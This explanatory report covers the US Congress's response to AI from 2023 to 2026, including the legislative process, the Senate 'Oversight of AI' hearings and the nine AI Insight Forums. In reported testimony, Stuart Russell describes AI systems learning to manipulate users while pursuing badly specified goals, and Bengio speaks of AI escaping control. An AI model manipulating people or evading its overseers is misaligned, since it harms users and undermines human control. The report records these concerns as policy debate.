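# The Senate AI Insight Forums and the US Congress's response to the AI surge of 2023

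## How a bill becomes law in Congress, and what drew attention to AI in 2023

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door sessions, held between September and December 2023, at which US senators heard more than 150 invited participants discuss artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran them with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators, known as the AI Working Group, published a 31-page "roadmap" for AI policy on 15 May 2024. Over the same months, committees in both chambers questioned the heads of AI companies in televised hearings, and members introduced hundreds of AI bills. Congress had never spent so much time on the subject. Yet as of early December 2026, it has passed no law that places binding safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. The period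 produced executive orders, spending proposals and a few narrow laws.

### The steps a bill must survive

A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsors have to start again in the next one. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan analysis to members, describes the stages from introduction to enactment.

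A new bill first goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee whose subject it touches and names one as the primary committee. In the Senate, it normally goes only to the committee that handles its main subject. This system suits AI poorly because a single AI bill can touch commerce, the courts, defense and elections. The AI Working Group gave that as a reason for holding forums alongside the committees' own work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

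Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and its chair chooses which ones get attention. Hearings are optional, but a bill normally needs a markup to advance. This is a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win the vote, so months without one usually mean that the chair lacks the votes or doesn't want to advance the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said his committee was working hard on a possible AI markup, then asked whether it would get bipartisan agreement.

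Approval in committee does not guarantee a vote by the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose what reaches the floor. They can use a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Or they can have the Rules Committee set the terms of debate for the bill, which then needs only a simple majority to pass. The majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four on that committee. A united House majority can therefore pass a bill without any votes from the other party.

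Unlike the House, the Senate has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. To force a vote, senators must invoke cloture. Sixteen of them sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree, usually 60 senators, up to 30 more hours of debate follow before the final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Opponents can also debate the motion to take up the bill, so supporters may need 60 votes twice and most of a week of floor time. Leaders seldom spend that long on a modest bill. Instead, they ask for unanimous consent, which is quick but which any one senator can refuse. Warning the leader of an objection in advance is called placing a hold.

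Both chambers must then pass identical text, either by trading amendments or by appointing a conference committee to negotiate a compromise. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which Congress rarely achieves, so members usually have to accommodate the president's position while drafting. Roll Call reported in September 2026 that President Donald Trump opposed federal restrictions on AI companies, and this opposition therefore affects a bill long before it reaches the White House.

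### Must-pass bills, and money that may never arrive

Members with a bill that cannot get its own floor time often try to attach it to legislation that Congress passes every year, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), enacted annually for more than sixty years, or the spending bills that keep the government open. Members have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but by May 2025 fewer than 30 had become law. The Congressional Research Service found that nearly half of those consisted of AI provisions in defense or appropriations acts. The broadest, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, was part of an NDAA and set up a White House office, an interagency committee and an advisory committee. None of the laws gave an agency broad authority over how private companies develop AI. These must-pass bills had carried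 instructions to federal agencies but no frontier-AI statute, and the party and committee leaders who negotiate the final text can drop a contested addition.

Those negotiations often run into the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Members who lost their seats or are retiring can still vote, and unfinished bills lapse when the session ends. The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023, reached that point at the end of 2024, and the 119th is reaching it now.

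An authorization creates or continues a program and usually caps its spending, while a separate law, called an appropriation, lets the agency spend money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal year 2024, but Congress later appropriated about $9.1 billion. A sum in an authorization bill or a policy report is therefore only a target until Congress appropriates the money.

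### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, based on powers granted by the Constitution or an existing statute. A president can use one to set rules for how agencies buy and use AI, order them to write guidance, or tell them to use their existing authority over companies. Executive orders cannot appropriate money, create a new crime or give an agency regulatory powers that Congress never granted. Courts enforce these limits. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills by executive order during the Korean War.

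Executive orders are also easier to undo than statutes, because a president can revoke them alone, while repealing a statute takes another Act of Congress. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included reporting requirements for advanced models, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Trump has since issued AI orders of his own, which the next president could likewise revoke. One of them, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

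### Who held power in the 118th Congress

Democrats and the independents aligned with them held 51 of the 100 Senate seats in 2023 and 2024. Republicans had won 222 of the 435 House seats, four more than a bare majority. As majority leader, Schumer could propose what the Senate took up, but he needed at least nine Republican votes for cloture. Speaker Kevin McCarthy controlled the House agenda until 3 October 2023, when eight Republicans joined the Democrats in voting him out. While the Senate forums were under way, the House went three weeks without an elected Speaker, until it chose Mike Johnson on 25 October. To become law, a frontier-AI bill therefore needed Schumer to give it Senate time, Republican votes in the Senate, a Republican Speaker willing to schedule it, and Biden's signature.

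House leaders announced a bipartisan AI task force of 24 members in February 2024, after the Senate forums had ended. The task force published 66 findings and 89 recommendations that December, when Congress had only weeks left to legislate. In January 2025, Republicans took control of the Senate and the presidency and kept the House, which let them set the agenda, but they were still several votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

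### What raised attention

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Members of Congress and their staff could try it themselves, unlike most of the AI systems discussed at earlier hearings.

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The leading laboratories kept training. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released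 a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the technology themselves.

The statement cannot account for all of Congress's attention to AI, because OpenAI's Sam Altman had testified in the Senate two weeks before it appeared. ChatGPT is a better candidate for what political scientists call a focusing event, though the evidence for that is mostly its timing.

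Congressional interest had also been growing for years. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) counted more than three times as many mentions of AI in the Congressional Record for the 2019–20 Congress as for the previous one. The jump in 2023 was steeper. In the table below, the witness counts come from Stanford HAI's 2026 report and the rest from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 2022 bill figure and the earlier figure for committee reports are calculated from the growth rates Stanford HAI gives.

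| Measure | Before the surge | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 5 in 2017; 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023; 102 in 2025 |
| Mentions of AI in committee reports | about 74 in 2021–22 | 136 in 2023–24 |
| Federal AI bills proposed | roughly 80 in 2022 | 171 in 2023; 221 in 2024 |

The number of AI laws Congress passed each year barely changed, even though members were proposing nearly three times as many AI bills as in 2022. Stanford HAI counted 27 federal AI laws from 2016 through 2024. Congress passed four of them in 2024, compared with an average of about three a year over the previous eight years.

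Some of that gap is normal, because Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills introduced on any subject, and many sponsors file bills to stake out a position. The count also treats an entire NDAA as one law, however many AI provisions it contains. State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2024, an average of fewer than three per state, compared with Congress's four. The number of federal laws is therefore weak evidence that Congress is unusually paralyzed over AI. A better sign is that none of them puts binding safety duties on frontier developers.

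Stanford HAI changed its method for the 2026 report, so no later annual figure continues the series. The new report counts 25 US laws from 2016 through 2025, fewer than the old method found over a shorter period. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted measure as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

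The mix of witnesses changed along with their number. Industry's share rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 27% in 2023–24 and 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10% and academia's from 26% to 15%.

### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

- 16 May 2023: Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
- 13 September 2023: Schumer opened the first AI Insight Forum. The last two took place on 6 December.
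- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- 15 May 2024: The AI Working Group published its roadmap.
- 31 July 2024: The Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills at a markup.
- 17 December 2024: The House task force published its report.
- 3 January 2025: The 118th Congress ended, and its pending AI bills lapsed.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.
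- 19 May 2025: Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill.
- December 2025: Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- 26 February 2026: Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced an AI standards bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
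- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft AI bill in circulation that included three years of preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- 21 July 2026: Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing frontier models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
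- 15–16 September 2026: Roll Call found no AI bill with a critical mass of support. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers had grown more willing to regulate but might not move quickly.
- 3 November 2026: Voters went to the polls in the midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, judged that the Democratic gains could bring a federal AI standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.
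- Early December 2026: The 119th Congress was in its lame-duck session, with no frontier-AI statute enacted and its pending bills due to lapse on 3 January 2027.

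## Public hearings with the leaders of AI companies

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the most prominent AI hearings of 2023. Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both testified and asked for binding rules on their own products. Two years after his first appearance, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval for AI would be disastrous.

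### What a hearing can do

Committees use hearings to question people in public and to collect material for drafting legislation later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the first session, includes written follow-up questions from four senators and submissions from outside groups. Senators can also test an idea on people it would affect and hear their objections before anyone writes a bill.

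Blumenthal swore in the witnesses, as the Judiciary Committee usually does. The oath matters most for statements of fact, because knowingly lying to Congress under oath is a crime. Questioned by John Kennedy, a Republican, Altman said he held no equity in OpenAI, and he told Hawley that the company was not yet training GPT-5. A witness who recommends a law is giving an opinion and can abandon it later without legal consequence.

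A committee needs a markup, not a hearing, to amend or approve a bill, and the committee holding the hearing may not control the whole subject. Republican Marsha Blackburn pointed out in May 2023 that the Commerce and Judiciary committees would both have to decide how to proceed on data privacy. Senators also had only seven minutes each, and Republican Lindsey Graham left Altman one minute to explain how AI could change warfare.

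### May 2023: three ideas of a regulator

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies. Thirteen senators attended. Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. The table combines their answers with details they gave elsewhere in the hearing.

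| Witness | Who would regulate | What would trigger the rules | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A new agency | A model above a set level of ability | Get a license, which the agency could revoke; pass tests for dangerous abilities; accept independent audits |
| Montgomery | Mainly existing regulators | A high-risk use of AI | Assess the effects on people; disclose training data and performance; tell people when they are dealing with AI |
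| Marcus | A new cabinet-level agency, ideally with an international counterpart | Release to a very large public, such as 100 million people | Pass a safety review before release; withdraw products the agency recalls |

Altman's licensing plan required Congress to define which models would need a license. When Democrat Jon Ossoff pressed him for a definition, Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that could change as algorithms improved. He preferred a test based on abilities, such as manipulating people's behavior or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A model's abilities are more closely related, but nobody can test for them until the model exists, which is too late to license its development, and Altman wanted licenses to cover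 development as well as release.

He also told Democrat Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023. A law on those terms might not have applied to GPT-4.

Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was softer. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of abilities, and a company might satisfy a registration rule just by notifying the government that a model exists. Graham raised the idea of a new agency, which the statement had not proposed, when he compared AI with nuclear power, which a dedicated commission licenses, and asked whether AI should have its own agency. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about the idea.

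Montgomery called IBM's approach "precision regulation", meaning that Congress would write the strictest rules for the riskiest uses and not regulate the technology itself. She told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary, since regulators already had authority in their own fields. Democrat Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker, another Democrat, later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she said "absolutely". Hirono pointed out that AI tools are difficult to regulate by use alone, because people can ask the same tool for a joke or for material to use in election fraud.

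Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a product widely, a developer would have to persuade outside scientists that its benefits outweighed its harms. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The result might be rules so burdensome that only large companies could comply.

Both leaders of the subcommittee had doubts about an AI agency. Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, said Congress could create ten agencies, but the companies would outmaneuver them unless they had money and scientific expertise. Hawley thought companies usually captured the federal agencies that regulated them, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more, and Hawley asked whether Congress was really any faster.

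Dick Durbin, the chair of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The same day, Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other industry leaders welcomed some oversight but had warned against rules they considered too heavy-handed. Both descriptions fit the hearing. Altman and Montgomery both wanted regulation but disagreed about whether it should apply to the model or to its use, and a bill would have to choose one approach or combine them.

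### July 2023: biological weapons and loss of control

Five senators attended the second hearing, on 25 July. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of the July session, Blumenthal calls those commitments vague and unenforceable and says he wants to use the hearing to write enforceable laws.

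Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, focused on biological weapons. Some steps in making one cannot be learned from Google or textbooks, which protects the public. Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity specialists and found that AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. If that trend continued, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, or by about mid-2026. He thought fully autonomous AI was further off, but perhaps not by much.

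His opening statement contained no figures from the study, so senators could not judge the trend. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution and had not established that the model could supply every missing step.

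Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a few decades. He was most worried that it could arrive in five years, because governments would have little time to prepare.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in his written statement that his research addresses how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than they are (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He told senators that AI systems can cause harm by pursuing a goal that their designers specified badly. For example, social media algorithms trained to maximize clicks learned to manipulate users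 to get them. He said nobody knows what goals large language models have absorbed from the human writing they imitate.

Blumenthal merged these forecasts when he said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for AI that could help with biological attacks, and Bengio replied that superhuman AI could be a couple of decades away. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) led with biological attack, the most concrete of the dangers.

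The witnesses agreed more closely on what to do. Amodei said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and by national security experts in government. He warned that the science of testing was so immature that approval could become a formality, and asked Congress to fund better measurement. Bengio wanted licenses, independent audits and research on defenses against AI that escapes control. He estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of such an AI appearing by a factor of perhaps 100, but did not explain how he reached that figure.

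Russell supported licensing and testing, and also called for mandatory recalls of systems that break the rules. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no agency could match the companies' research. He argued that a recall would force a company to spend its own money on understanding how its product worked, because it could not sell the product until it had proved the fault would never recur.

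Hawley mainly doubted the Senate, where he had heard a lot of talk about large technology companies but seen no movement to bring meaningful legislation to the floor. He asked whether the leaders of both parties would act this time. Democrat Amy Klobuchar warned that without quick action, the bipartisan mood could give way to partisanship and then inaction.

By then the May hearing had contributed to one bill. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Witnesses had told the subcommittee that it should not cover AI, and a few weeks before the July session Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to exclude AI from the law's protection. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected.

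### September 2023 and September 2024: the framework and the insiders

By the third hearing, on 12 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a legislative framework that included licensing, so they could ask witnesses about a specific proposal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing for the most advanced models. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that lawmakers might settle for half measures. He argued that transparency rules, bias checks and ethics principles were useful, but that Congress also needed to limit the power of the companies that build and use AI.

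William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was the most skeptical, dismissing uncontrollable AGI as science fiction. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the AI "genie" was already out of the bottle, because algorithms are widely published and anyone can send software around the world instantly.

If Dally was right, a US license would do little to control the technology. Altman had argued the opposite in May, saying that international standards were workable because few companies could make competitive chips and the United States had power over them. Amodei had likewise described the chip supply chain as a bottleneck. Both views are partly right. A government cannot easily recall a model once anyone can download it, but training a new frontier model takes many specialized chips, which governments can track and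 restrict. Dally's employer sells most of those chips, so it had an interest in the answer.

The series then covered journalism in January 2024 and election deepfakes in April. Former AI company insiders testified at the final hearing, on 17 September 2024: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

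The hearing took place less than four months before the 118th Congress ended. Saunders thought AGI could arrive in as little as three years. He also testified that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Altman had told the subcommittee 16 months earlier that OpenAI put significant effort into safety at every level. Both statements can be true, but senators could not have learned about the security weakness from Altman's testimony. Toner said that leading companies were treating AGI as an entirely serious goal and that people outside the industry often failed to realize this. Harris called voluntary self-regulation a myth.

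### How much did industry shape the discussion?

Leach studied how people talked about AI in all six hearings and which kinds of regulation that talk made seem reasonable. She classified the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. She reports three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for cancer; that its advance is inevitable; and that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests, which she calls "AI nationalism". In her view, these beliefs make present harms seem worth accepting and strict limits seem futile or un-American.

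Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and puts the number at ten out of sixteen participants. Her appendix supports neither statement. It lists 21 witnesses, the same total as in her methods section, and she classifies eight of them (38%) purely as industry. Adding the three she assigns to both industry and research makes 11 (52%), and adding two former industry figures makes 13 (62%).

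The best count of people speaking for technology companies is eight, because the larger totals include critics such as Marcus and Saunders. Industry was still better represented at these hearings than at congressional AI hearings in general, for which Stanford HAI put its share at 27% in the same Congress. At the first three hearings, which dealt most directly with regulating AI models, five of the nine witnesses came from companies.

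The transcripts also complicate her account of influence. She quotes Durbin on AI's "enormous" potential as an example of senators accepting the industry's view, but Durbin said this in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken. He may have picked up the idea earlier from companies or from the news. She quotes Russell's estimate that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion, but leaves out his next point, that Alan Turing had expected machines to take control. She presents Altman's concern for small companies and open-source developers as an argument for unfettered development, but he was answering Ossoff's question about which models a licensing law should cover, and he went on to propose intense licensing for the most capable ones.

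Her evidence on inevitability is stronger. Blumenthal and Booker dismissed a pause in AI development as unrealistic, even though Bengio, Russell and Marcus had signed the letter asking for one. Marcus agreed with Booker. That belief narrowed the options senators were willing to discuss, but they still supported strong rules. Blumenthal, Graham and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, all favored a new agency.

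Leach's method can show that senators and executives described AI in similar terms, but not who persuaded whom, because she did not compare senators' views before and after the hearings. It also cannot show an effect on votes, since she did not examine any, and the Judiciary Committee never voted on a licensing bill in that Congress.

### What company leaders asked for later

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. The hearing was about winning the AI race with China. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed process of prior approval, and Altman said it would be disastrous. He also said companies would struggle to comply with 50 sets of state rules, and asked for a single, light-touch federal framework.

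Cruz's question was slanted and did not mention Altman's earlier plan, but even allowing for the wording, Altman's position had changed. A license of the kind he proposed in 2023 would have required developers to get government approval before releasing the most capable general-purpose models, whereas the EU's AI Act does not require such approval for any of them. OpenAI's models had also become much more capable in the meantime, which brought them closer to the threshold he once wanted Congress to set.

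Altman's testimony does not make clear why he changed his mind. Chinese competitors had become stronger, and Republicans who opposed new AI rules controlled the Senate and the White House. Commercial interest would also explain the change, since a license might now delay OpenAI's own products. In 2023 Altman had also named the risk of slowing American companies while China advanced, but he presented it then as a danger to avoid when designing an agency.

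Amodei continued to ask for federal rules, though weaker ones. In 2023 he had wanted models to pass safety tests before release. In a New York Times essay in June 2025, he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and called for a national law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. A company could still release a model that did badly on the tests under such a law.

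## How the nine AI Insight Forums worked

On 21 June 2023, five weeks after Sam Altman's first Senate testimony, Chuck Schumer spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued that hearings alone would not produce good AI legislation. He proposed the SAFE Innovation framework, a set of aims for Congress, and the AI Insight Forums, a new kind of meeting for working out how to meet those aims.

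### The SAFE Innovation framework

Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* gives the speech as he prepared it. Schumer called innovation the "north star" of AI policy, but thought it would stall if people did not believe AI was safe. The letters of SAFE stood for what he wanted alongside it:

- Security: keeping powerful AI from foreign adversaries and criminal groups, and protecting workers whose jobs it threatens.
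- Accountability: stopping companies from using AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or discriminate in hiring, and making sure creators get credit for their work.
- Foundations: protecting elections and democratic values.
- Explainability: letting users find out why an AI system gave a particular answer.

The framework contained no rules and named no agency to enforce any. On innovation, Schumer mostly asked questions, such as how much the government should spend and how to balance private AI systems against open ones. He was most specific about explainability, saying that companies should have to give users a simple account of where an answer came from, without revealing their algorithms. He admitted that even experts did not always know why a system produced the answers it did, so companies might have been unable to comply. Early in the speech he named "the risk of being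 unable to manage this technology altogether", but did not return to it under any of the four headings.

Schumer complained that in hearings each senator gets five minutes and asks about a different issue, so nobody follows a problem through. He also said AI was changing so fast that it would be different by the time Congress acted. Congress had little earlier legislation to build on, so he wanted people with opposing views in one room, doing "years of work in a matter of months".

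The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* disputed Schumer's remark that lawmakers were starting from scratch, since Congress and federal agencies had already taken many steps on AI. His point about speed also has a weakness, because a hearing takes only a day and bills usually stall later, when they need a markup, floor time and 60 votes. A better discussion could help with those steps only if it changed senators' minds.

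Schumer said the committees must remain the key drivers of AI policy. A week earlier, he had asked their chairs to look for areas where they could work with the other party.

### How a session ran

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group first held three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, ending with a classified one for the whole Senate. Its four members then chose the participants for the forums. They wrote in their roadmap that they wanted each session to include companies that build or use AI, suppliers of hardware and software, academics, and civil society groups such as unions and civil rights organizations. Any senator and relevant Senate staff could attend. Senators from both parties criticized the group for keeping out reporters and the public.

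The hosts asked participants for advance written statements of up to five pages, according to Bourgon's *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). At the first forum, each participant spoke for up to three minutes on a subject of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion. The forum lasted most of a day, with a lunch break. Senators other than the hosts listened and could not ask questions.

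Later sessions were shorter and less formal. The second lasted three hours and the fourth two. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* describes experts answering attendees' questions at the third and fourth. The hosts sometimes split the time in half. The fourth forum covered risks and then opportunities, and the sixth covered privacy and then liability. When 16 people shared two hours, each had an average of seven and a half minutes. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity and technology, said she ran out of time to return to the subject of discrimination by banks' algorithms.

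Schumer's office published the hosts' remarks and most of the written statements, but no transcript. The roadmap's appendix links to statements from 20 of the 21 participants in the second forum and none from the first. Outsiders therefore know much more about what participants planned to say than about how they answered one another. The fullest account of the discussions is Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), which relies heavily on interviews with people who were present, and they could choose what to repeat.

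News reports counted 22 participants at the first forum, while the roadmap lists 31. Nine of the 31 came from organizations that already had someone on the list. Nick Clegg, for example, worked for Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. The roadmap probably counts colleagues who accompanied the 22 main speakers.

### The nine sessions

The table relies mainly on Miller's tracker.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Some of the participants | Main agreement or dispute |
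|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | Elon Musk (Tesla, X), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Liz Shuler (AFL-CIO) | All agreed that government should have a role; they disagreed about a new agency |
| 24 October | Innovation | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute), Derrick Johnson (NAACP) | Broad support for more federal research money; dispute over how much regulation was reasonable |
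| 1 November | Workforce | Daron Acemoglu (MIT), Bonnie Castillo (National Nurses United), Chris Hyams (Indeed) | Speakers wanted employers to consult workers; unions wanted bargaining rights to guarantee it |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | Arvind Narayanan (Princeton), Hoan Ton-That (Clearview AI), Lisa Rice (National Fair Housing Alliance) | Dispute over whether facial recognition mainly helps police and soldiers or enables surveillance |
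| 8 November | Elections and democracy | Jocelyn Benson (Michigan secretary of state), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Neil Potts (Facebook) | Dispute over whether existing laws were enough and whether labeling AI content would work |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | Mark Surman (Mozilla), Daniel Castro (Center for Data Innovation), Chris Lewis (Public Knowledge) | Broad agreement that AI legislation needed privacy rules; dispute over who should be liable for harm |
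| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland (SAG-AFTRA), Ben Sheffner (Motion Picture Association), Cynthia Rudin (Duke) | Dispute over a federal right to control copies of one's voice and likeness |
| 6 December | Long-term risk | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Malo Bourgon (MIRI), Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz) | Dispute over whether extreme risks were real and deserved priority |
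| 6 December | National security | Alex Karp (Palantir), Michèle Flournoy (WestExec), Patrick Toomey (ACLU) | Industry wanted more spending and faster adoption; civil liberties groups wanted enforceable safeguards |

Todd Young said in late November that he was a little surprised not to find more disagreement about the role of government. The format may partly explain this, because participants could agree on a principle without settling its wording.

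Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said most people at the sixth forum agreed that whoever was best placed to prevent a harm should be liable for it. But one company may supply the training data for an AI product, another may build the model, and a third may turn it into an application. The principle doesn't settle which of them should pay when something goes wrong, so legislators would have to specify that in a statute.

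The participants also disagreed about whether Section 230's legal shield should cover generative AI. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project argued in a written statement that generative AI creates new content and so falls outside the shield. Castro's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* opposed making online services liable for using AI when nearly identical services without AI were not liable. He wanted Congress to amend the law, arguing that a chatbot, like a search engine, responds to users with material drawn from third parties.

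At the seventh forum, participants debated a draft bill, the NO FAKES Act, which senators of both parties had proposed to protect people against digital copies of their voice or likeness made without consent. Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, endorsed its protections soon after a 118-day strike in which AI had been an issue. Sheffner said the film studios could support the bill only if its sponsors strengthened its free-speech protections.

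Other participants raised problems that a general promise of AI safeguards would not have covered. Narayanan said some AI products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, did not appear to work for anyone, so testing them for bias would not be enough. He suggested minimum performance standards for AI used in important decisions. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that mandatory labels for AI content in political ads could apply to an ad that used AI only to generate captions.

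### The first forum, 13 September 2023

The heads of several of the largest American technology companies attended the opening session. They included Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Arvind Krishna of IBM. Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executives of Microsoft and Google, also attended.

Labor's representatives included Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild and Shuler, who leads the country's largest federation of unions. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, also attended. Critics still thought the companies had too large a share of the seats.

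*Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported parts of the discussion from attendees' accounts. Musk and Schmidt raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Zuckerberg talked about open and closed models, and Gates talked about feeding the hungry. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, said she tried to draw attention to harms that AI was already causing.

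Schumer then asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Everyone in the room raised a hand, according to his account in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, described the same vote to reporters.

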